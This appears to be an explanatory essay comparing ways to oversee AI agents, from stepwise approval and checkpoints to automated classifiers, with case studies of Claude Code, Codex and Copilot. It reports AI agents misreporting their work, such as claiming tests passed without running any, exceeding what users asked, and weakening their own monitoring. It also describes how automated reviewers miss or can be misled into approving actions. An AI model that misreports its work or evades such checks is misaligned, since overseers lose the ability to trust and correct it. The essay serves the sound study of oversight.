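*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together performed better in routine conditions. Workload also tended to fall, though this pattern was weaker. But when the automation failed, performance and situation awareness were both worse at higher degrees of automation. These costs were most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

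AI agents choose actions, so they are well past that boundary. Stepwise approval is past it too, because the agent still chooses each step and the approver decides only whether to accept it. The meta-analysis therefore supports approval over monitoring less than it might seem to. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris poses a bigger problem for monitoring, since people who kept some part in the decisions lost less awareness than those who had none. The problem is greatest when the overseer glances at a scrolling list and waits for something to look wrong.

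Research on agents has begun to draw on this literature. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) cites Bainbridge, as well as Endsley and Kiris, and argues that an agent's consequential decisions, and the evidence behind them, should be easier for users to inspect.

### Active monitoring and displays that support it

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the change from active to passive processing of information. Defenders of monitoring can argue that, if passivity is the cause, an overseer who predicts the agent's next move, checks the prediction and looks for problems should lose less awareness. The reactor operators worked this way and stayed involved without having to approve each valve movement. The argument is still an inference, because the control-room studies did not compare active operators with passive ones after a failure.

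The other part of the reply concerns what the overseer sees. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, started from earlier reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents. These reviews had found that the errors behind the accidents arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not, or could not have, anticipated. Designers usually planned a control room by listing possible faults and working out what information an operator would need to diagnose each, a method that by definition leaves out faults nobody thought of.

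Vicente and Rasmussen proposed starting with what must be true when the plant works. A plant's purpose, its construction and the laws of nature create fixed relations between its variables, which they call constraints. For example, the water flowing into a simple tank must equal the water flowing out plus any rise in the level. A leak breaks this relation, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone foresaw it. Operators detect a fault by detecting a broken constraint, so they need to see every variable in that constraint. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the display has to cover every constraint that matters to the plant's goals.

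That would be too much to read at once, so the designers arrange it in levels, from the purpose of the system down to the location and appearance of its parts. Each level shows how the one above it is achieved. A technician with a broken television can begin with its general functions, find that the power supply is at fault and then examine only the components connected to it. An operator can likewise begin with the plant's goals and go into detail only where something is wrong.

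The display should also let people see a problem without calculating it. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. Arithmetic produced more exactly correct answers, but some were wildly wrong, which made the spread of answers more than ten times as large. Judgements by eye were rarely exact but always close. Someone monitoring an agent to catch large departures early can usually tolerate that imprecision.

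The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 shows how inadequate displays can lead people to intervene wrongly. According to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but no instrument showed the water level. The operators believed that the valve had closed and that the water level was too high. They discounted gauges that suggested otherwise and overrode an emergency pump. The automation had worked correctly, and their intervention made things worse. An overseer who misunderstands what an agent is doing could also make things worse, for instance by stopping a database migration halfway through the one operation that must not be interrupted.

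For the database move, a display in this style might track four constraints: every record in the old database has a counterpart in the new one, at least two complete copies of the original records exist, nothing has changed outside the two servers, and every program that worked before the move still works. The overseer would see these constraints first and could open the commands listed under any that had been violated.

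In version B, the third line breaks at step 22. The fourth breaks when the library update disables the sales report, and the overseer can see this without reconstructing the agent's reasoning. The display also helps with version A, where a person who watches only the commands would react too late. The number of complete copies falls from two to one when the agent converts the records in place, before the disk fills up at step 41. The overseer could pause the agent and make another backup without knowing that it was about to delete the first.

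Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that displaying information doesn't guarantee that anyone will attend to it or interpret it correctly, and they reported only preliminary experimental support for their framework. Applying it to agents raises two further difficulties. First, the display has to take its facts from the servers and the harness, because an agent that mistook the only backup for leftover files would also misreport the number of copies. Second, a reactor's constraints come largely from physics and engineering, while many of an agent's come from what its user wants. Unless somebody at the company decides before the run whether the agent may edit the billing system, the display will show step 22 as part of the move.

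## The case for checking plans, checkpoints and results

Someone at the company must decide whether the agent may edit the billing system, and the easiest time to decide is before the run. If the agent must first submit a plan listing every program that reads from the old database, a reviewer will see billing on the list and can either tell the agent to leave it alone or ask the billing team to make the change. Supporters of the third position want people to make a few decisions of this size and leave the steps in between to the agent.

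Policy writers have moved towards this view. A scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principle on human oversight assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It calls for structured human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. An agent that proves reliable can need fewer approvals. The principle is broader than the third position because it also accepts monitoring and oversight assisted by AI.

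IMDA, the Singapore government agency for digital technology and media, asks organisations to define significant checkpoints that need human approval, for instance before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also asks them to audit their human oversight regularly, because automation bias is a bigger concern with more capable agents.

For the database move, four checks might replace the 60 approvals. A person would read the plan, look at the backups before the agent overwrites the original records, compare the old and new databases before the website switches over, and try out the finished system. Nobody would have to watch the agent between checks. None of these checks would catch the deletion in version A, which happens between two of them, but a reviewer who looked at the backups could ask for a second backup.

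### Where to put the checks

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated where to place checkpoints. They began by having eight people oversee agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and cooking in the video game Overcooked. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six were unsure when to look even when they could take control at any time, which is a problem for monitoring too. The participants didn't want to approve everything either. One said "I'd rather do it myself" than check every step.

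Participants mostly dealt with errors in the same order. They compared the agent's final screen with what they expected (confirm). If it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one (diagnose). They told the agent how to fix it (correct), then waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards (redo). A late check leaves more steps to search and repeat, but every extra check takes time even when nothing is wrong. The scheduling model places checkpoints to minimize the expected total time.

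Let pₘ be the probability that the agent gets step m right, given that all the steps before it were right. Assume that after one wrong step, everything that follows is also wrong until the user corrects the error. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step i and will next check after step j. The probability that this check finds no errors is P = pᵢ₊₁ × … × pⱼ. The probability that the first error is at step m is q(m) = pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ).

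Let c, d, f and r be the times needed to confirm a state, inspect one step during diagnosis, correct an error and redo one step. If these times are the same for every step, the expected time from step i to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ q(m) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every possible first error, from step i + 1 to step j. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards with the best choice of later checks, and it is zero after the final check. The user always spends c on the check. If the work is right, they carry on from step j. If the first error is at step m, they inspect m − i steps, correct the error, wait for the agent to redo j − m + 1 steps and continue from step m − 1, the last one they know to be right.

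The calculation starts at the end of the task and works backwards, because the time left at any point depends on the time left at later points. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, five steps have success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. They leave out the time for corrections because the user has to fix every error wherever the checks are placed.

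If the user has confirmed everything up to step 4, the only check left comes after step 5 and takes one unit. With probability 0.15 the step is wrong, in which case the user spends one unit finding the error and one waiting for the agent to redo the step, and is then back at the same point. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.53 units.

After step 3 the user has a choice. Checking after step 4 and again after step 5 takes 3.06 units on average. With a single check after step 5, an error at step 4 means one inspection and two steps to redo, while an error at step 5 means two inspections and one step to redo. The equation is V(3) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.85 × 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 1.53), and the answer is 2.39 units. The single check is better. Repeating this comparison back to the start gives the full schedule:

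| Last step confirmed | Best next check | Expected time to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
| Step 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| Step 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| Step 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.51 |

The user should check after step 2 and, if all is well, again after step 5. This takes about 7.5 units of time on average, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These figures exclude the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. The early check is worthwhile because the agent gets both of the first two steps right only 49% of the time. It gets all of the last three right 65% of the time, so they can share a check. If the check after step 2 shows that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, the next check moves to step 3.

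The best number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, the best schedule had a single check at the end.

### How the schedule worked with people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people oversee a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and the video game Overcooked, with 8 to 16 steps per task. The agent made errors that real agents had made, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. They also did one trial in which the agent made no error.

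Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took without. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints. Users spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they only had to consider the latest steps. They also spent less time on diagnosis and redoing.

Checkpoints helped most when errors came early in the task, cutting the total time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when errors came in the middle, and increased it by 4.5% when errors came late. This suggests that a company with time for only one checkpoint should usually put it early, unless the dangerous steps come later.

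The placement of checkpoints seems to matter less than their number. In simulations of the same three tasks, schedules with randomly placed checkpoints took only slightly longer than the calculated schedule, as long as they had about the right number of checkpoints. Every step within a task had the same chance of success, so careful placement could gain little. Placement should matter more when unreliable steps are clustered, as in the five-step example.

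People may misjudge how many checks a task needs. Participants thought grocery shopping needed few because it seemed trivial, but the agent often got it wrong.

The experiment is good evidence that some checkpoints are better than none when agents make frequent mistakes. It is weaker evidence against the other positions, because participants did not try approving every step or monitoring freely. Six of the seven trials contained an error, so participants had more reason to look carefully than most users do. Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the average trial, so someone who works on something else during the run would save less of their own time than the study suggests, and each checkpoint would interrupt that work.

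### Harm and missed errors

The scheduling model minimises the user's time, so it counts an error as the time needed to repair it. This is reasonable for a wrong item in a shopping cart, but in version A of the database move, redoing the work cannot restore the backup. A 16-step task with 99% reliability per step still contains an error in about 15% of runs, and under the model the user would check only at the end. That is efficient for typing mistakes but reckless if one of the steps can delete the only copy of a customer's records.

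Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting money, risk and emotional strain as well as the time spent redoing a step. That would help only partly, because their checkpoints come after steps. Suppose step 3 in the example deletes a folder. A higher penalty for redoing it would strengthen the case for checking after step 2, so that the agent doesn't delete anything because of an earlier mistake, but it wouldn't reduce the 10% chance that step 3 is itself the mistake. To prevent that, a person has to see the command before it runs. Zhou and colleagues also propose mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. In practice, this adds the first position's short list of approvals to the checkpoint schedule.

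The model also assumes that a check always reveals an error if there is one. In the researchers' own preliminary study, however, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In three of these, all in Overcooked, participants noticed an unexpected result but could not find the first error, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later. In the other two, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it was debatable whether this was an error. Version B raises the same difficulty at a checkpoint, because updating the billing system may look like careful work.

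In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice errors in finished work. Their 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They missed them because they ran only generic checks, didn't produce evidence that could expose the defect, or misread the evidence they had.

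Missing an error at a checkpoint does more damage than the time calculation suggests, because the user then treats all the earlier steps as correct. Suppose users catch only half of the errors at the check after step 2. The agent gets at least one of the first two steps wrong in 51% of runs, so the user would confirm faulty work in about a quarter of all runs. The user might still notice at the final check that something is wrong, but would start looking for the cause at step 3, after the step where the error occurred.

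Checkpoints work best when they include a test whose failure would be obvious. For example, after an agent copies a database, a reviewer who is asked whether the copy looks complete may only glance at the screen. Counting the rows in both databases and opening 50 random records gives the reviewer a result that is hard to misread.

### What a plan prevents

Reviewing the plan happens before any step has gone wrong, so its purpose is to prevent errors. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used joint planning to prevent mistakes, in addition to reacting to them. There is some evidence that involving people during the work improves results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, and reports better performance than in fully autonomous approaches. Cocoa lets people plan and carry out research tasks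 jointly with an agent, and the other two let them pause the agent, reject its plans or approve particular steps.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants who oversaw agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening once such an action became visible did not improve as much. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

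Misunderstandings could explain this pattern. Zhou and colleagues note that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals rather than faulty execution, and a user can correct a misunderstood goal while reading the plan. The full disk in version A is different because nobody misunderstood the goal, and reading the plan would not have prepared anyone to recognise the folder as the only backup. Agents may also work better from a written plan, whether or not a person reads it. To the extent that this explains the lower rate of problematic actions, it supports planning rather than human oversight of plans.

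Participants' accounts in the comparison suggest that successful intervention depended both on having controls and on being able to recognise when a risky moment called for judgement. An agent that asks for approval of a plan identifies one such moment, but the user has to recognise any that come later.

*ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of developers running several coding agents in parallel, had a similar result. It tested an automatically updated overview organised around the agents' plans. The overview helped developers notice when an agent needed intervention, but their interventions did not become significantly more successful and they did not feel significantly more in control. It seemed to direct their attention to idle and blocked agents, and away from the details they needed to intervene effectively. One participant reported being less likely to ask follow-up questions and "deeply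 inspect."

### Plans and reports that don't match the work

An agent usually writes a report when it finishes a task. A person who reads only the plan and the report will miss any difference between those documents and what the agent did.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) looked for such differences in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The harness had logged 355,942 tool calls, giving the researchers a record the agents had not written themselves. To compare the planned steps, the tool calls and the claims in the final reports, the researchers sorted them into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

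In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Their reports also left out most of what they did. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. When a language model was given only the reports and asked which types of action the agent had taken, its answers matched the logs poorly, with an average score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

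A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be as long as the log, so being brief is not a fault in itself. The more serious problem is that some reports contain claims the log does not support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and had not run any tests. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but the log contained no command to create one.

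It is uncertain how often this happens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check the claims against the logs, then checked a sample of 99 by hand. The model judged 67% of the sample to be supported, but the human coder judged only 36% to be. Agreement was so poor that the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The human figure is not an estimate for reports in general either, because the researchers had chosen the sample to cover the model's different verdicts. *CURA* (2026), which presents an alarm system for agents that operate a computer, gives a clearer and more worrying figure. In its tests, 90% of failed runs still ended with a claim of success, and the agent did not declare failure in any of them.

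Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan relative to the log. A reader would then get an account of the planned work when the agent had done something different. But part of this pattern follows from how they measured it. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, so the measure can show a closer match to the plan only when the agent has departed from it. The individual false claims are stronger evidence against relying on reports.

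Supporters of plan review can reply that the figure for abandoned steps is weak evidence about plans that a person has approved. The researchers took the plans from the agents' task lists and from the agents' remarks about what they would do next, and these two sources agreed poorly. In a hand-checked sample of 171 planned steps that software had extracted from the remarks, 33 were not in the text. Departing from a plan was also unrelated to whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Often the agent had probably just learned something and adapted, as a competent person would.

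This reply preserves a role for plans but weakens the case for the way people use them. If agents regularly depart from their plans for good reasons, an approved list of steps offers little protection, and an alarm at every departure would go off too often. An approved plan is more useful when it sets limits that hold however the agent does the work, such as staying within the two servers and always keeping two complete copies of the original records.

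Reviewers can also avoid relying on the agent's report. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and what had happened on the screen. An activity list might show a click on July 4th while the calendar had July 9th selected, and a user would have to look at the calendar to see the error. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the plan, the log and the report together, and marking every claim of success that no logged action verified. For example, "All tests pass" would carry a warning if no tests had run.

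Their data also suggest that mandatory checkpoints before irreversible steps would add little work. Only 1,148 of the logged actions, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. Stopping before each of them would have interrupted the developers about once every five sessions on average. The pattern would miss a deletion inside a script, so the true number is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher before the approvals became a burden.

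Consequential choices that are reversible, like the edit to billing in version B, are harder to find in a log of 60 steps. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitoring software can identify consequential choices that an agent did not flag to the user and locate the evidence for them. A monitor that did this well would show the reviewer at the next checkpoint the change to billing's connection settings and the command that made it, even if the agent reported only that the migration was on schedule.

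## The case for letting software check the steps

Software that can pick out the consequential steps in a finished run could also check steps before they happen. Supporters of the fourth position keep the main idea of stepwise approval but give most of the decisions to a program. People set the program's limits and decide the cases it escalates.

Part of the argument is that approval prompts can make an agent less safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, switched off every restriction to escape the prompts. Others wrote rules that allowed far too much, such as any command beginning with "python", and some approved commands they didn't fully understand. Software can answer the prompts at any hour and without fatigue.

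People also seem to push back more on larger decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the second figure as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it gets.

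### How auto mode decides

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before it edited files or ran most commands. Most sessions now start in auto mode, where each action goes through a series of checks in a fixed order, described in Anthropic's documentation.

The harness first applies the allow, deny and ask rules that the user or an administrator has written. Auto mode disables allow rules that would let the agent run any code, because those rules could let dangerous commands skip the remaining checks.

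If no rule applies, the harness allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the agent's working folder. The user can review those edits later, since software projects normally keep earlier versions of their files.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version launched in March 2026, which worked in two stages. The first stage gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage reasoned about the same material before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%.

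The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it toward a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of the agent's steps, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a classifier that doesn't see the agent's explanations or results cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, but the classifier then missed more actions that exceeded the user's request. It missed the fewest of these when given the commands alone, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

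By default, the classifier blocks production deployments and migrations, changes to shared infrastructure, new access permissions, sensitive data leaving the company, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Users can lift many of these blocks by specifically authorizing the action in the conversation. For example, to let the agent overwrite a branch of a shared project, a user must name the branch. Users can also add limits, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so it loses such a limit if the harness drops that message to shorten a long conversation, which can't happen with a deny rule.

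When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user is notified and can still approve the action. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. In an automated run with no way to ask a person, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

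The database move would reach the classifier early, because production migrations are on the block list. The company would have to specify which database the agent may move, and where. In version B, the edit to the billing system's settings at step 22 would probably go to the classifier too. The classifier might handle that edit better than a tired approver, since it gets the original request with every check and is never shown the agent's plausible reason.

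Version A is harder because the rule about existing files doesn't cover the backup folder, which the agent created during the session. To block the deletion, the classifier would have to infer from the earlier commands that the folder holds the only good copy, without a listing of its contents.

Some companies add their own limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he doesn't want the agent to act for him there.

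### Auto-review and assisted permissions

OpenAI's design starts with a sandbox, a boundary around the files and network connections that a program can reach. The operating system enforces this boundary whatever the agent tries to do. By default, Codex runs with network access off and can usually touch only the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Codex works without review inside its sandbox but must request approval to go outside it, for instance to use the network or edit a file elsewhere. Under Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers that request in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same.

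Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer allowed 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

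The reviewer has more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It usually receives the results of earlier steps and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. In version A, it could look inside the folder before deciding whether to allow the deletion. But it is also more exposed to planted text and to the agent's account of what it is doing. During testing, OpenAI found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

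After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the software reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. The denial then stands unless somebody changes the settings.

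GitHub (2026) chose a simpler arrangement, called assisted permissions, for its coding agent Copilot. A language model approves the requests it classifies as clearly safe and sends all others to the user. Doubtful requests therefore reach the user immediately, whereas Claude Code and Codex first give the agent a chance to find another way. Copilot's users can expect more prompts, but they get to decide the doubtful cases themselves.

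The companies also differ in their defaults. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, where they still started with manual approval. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also be the default for most of its other apps on individual and team plans. In September, the user was still the default reviewer in Codex. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, users of the desktop app had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it. Copilot's users can choose assisted permissions, or an employer can make them the default. If the employer's default isn't available, the session starts with manual approval.

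### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic has compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how severe the harm was, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

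Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose the mode for each session rather than being assigned one at random, so the work done in the two modes may differ. Some users chose according to risk. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro leaves it when the agent's work will reach other teams. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more of the work in which a serious accident is possible. They would then show more harm, possibly at every level of severity, even if both kinds of review worked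 equally well.

Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead, because the safety systems may flag more sessions in one mode than in the other. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then occur in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have the worse record despite its lower percentage. This could happen if the systems often flag dangerous commands that the classifier then blocks. If the systems instead flagged 3,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest.

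Some differences between the groups may have counted against auto mode, since its sessions run longer without interruption and leave more time for something to go wrong. The comparison still gives some support to the fourth position, but it cannot show that auto mode caused the lower figure. Anthropic could test this better by assigning the starting mode at random and counting serious harm in all sessions. Its experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoided self-selection by giving people and the classifier the same dangerous commands, and the classifier caught far more of them.

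### Classifiers and sandboxes

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objects to depending on a model's judgement because AI-based protections are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can get different answers. He would rather have a sandbox that limits access to files and network connections by fixed rules. He points out that auto mode lets an agent install the software packages a project already lists. If the list doesn't specify exact versions, the agent may install one that an attacker has tampered with. He noted that an attack of this kind, involving a package called LiteLLM, had happened that morning.

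Anthropic's tests give some support to his objection. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, which cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had no access to, the stronger classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so ordinary work should produce far fewer misses, though an attacker who can keep trying needs only one miss to succeed.

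The evidence on planted instructions is more favourable to software review, though it is stronger for Auto-review than for auto mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without automatic checks, so auto mode had very little left to prevent. Against an OpenAI model, the success rate was 19.03% without checks and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

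Supporters of classifiers reply to Willison that a sandbox takes work to maintain and that many useful tasks require people to loosen its restrictions. For example, the agent moving the database must be able to reach both servers and change data on them. A sandbox that allowed access only to those servers would stop version B at step 22, but it would not prevent the deletion in version A if the backup is on one of them.

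A company can use both a sandbox and automated review. Claude Code's sandbox can run alongside auto mode, and Codex relies on its sandbox to determine which actions go to review. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, it requires the sandbox and a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But auto-review doesn't examine actions that the sandbox already allows, so a company that opens the sandbox to both database servers may also remove the review of what the agent does there.

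### When the software misses a step

If a classifier wrongly allows a step under auto mode, no person sees the command before it runs. The 17% miss rate at launch is a rough estimate of how often this could happen when an agent oversteps. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they were not a random sample.

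In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Version B is prone to the same mistake, because a request to move the database could be mistaken for permission to change everything connected to it.

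Software review may also leave fewer people watching. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, and the manager at Garner Health says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. This is a benefit when the classifier is right, but a mistake may go unnoticed until somebody reviews the finished work.

Defenders can answer that human approval was often a weak safeguard. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts turned off, and for those users the classifier adds a check where there was none. The benefit is less clear for people who did read their prompts. Anthropic wrote in its engineering account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action by hand. In March the company presented auto mode mainly as an alternative to skipping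 permissions. By making it the default, Anthropic extended it to people who had been approving actions themselves, reasoning that the typical user doesn't do so carefully.

The checking software can itself become a target. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. Anthropic's block list includes attempts by the agent to operate Claude Code's own controls or rewrite its session records. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not defend against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could word a harmful request to look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

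Anthropic still advises users to review actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems. By that standard, a person should approve at least the dangerous steps of the database move. The advice is easy to follow when the danger is obvious from the start, but a small task can grow into a production change while the agent is in auto mode and the user is doing something else.

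An ask rule deals with part of this problem, because it sends chosen commands to the user without turning auto mode off. The company could write one for every delete command. Such a rule would miss a deletion inside a script, but the classifier might catch it, because Anthropic instructs it to consider what a script does as well as the command that starts it.

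## How often people catch a bad step they are asked to approve

If the company moving its database writes an ask rule for delete commands, someone is asked to allow or refuse the deletion in version A. The backup is kept only if that person refuses. People refused 13.6% of the bad steps in one August 2026 study and about 60% in another.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published the larger experiment when it made auto mode, its software check on an agent's steps, the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

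The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so having them review everything it let through would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the decline may be due to differences in which testers reached 50 prompts. People who approve without reading get through more prompts in an hour, so unless the dangerous commands were swapped in at random times, the late cases would include more people who had never read the prompts.

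Anthropic sells the classifier, and obviously dangerous commands are the easiest kind for a classifier to block. The deletion in version A, by contrast, would look ordinary. The announcement also gives no figure for harmless commands refused during the experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. These reservations mostly apply to the classifier's 89%. The human reviewers' 13.6% is harder to dismiss, because an obviously dangerous command should be easy for people to catch too.

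### What approval rates reveal

In Anthropic's usage data, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. These figures are weaker evidence of how often people catch a bad step. If one prompt in 1,000 asked for something dangerous, the approval rate would be about 97% whether users caught all of those prompts or none. The rejected plans show that people don't approve everything, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single prompt does.

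Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point avoided approval prompts by bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

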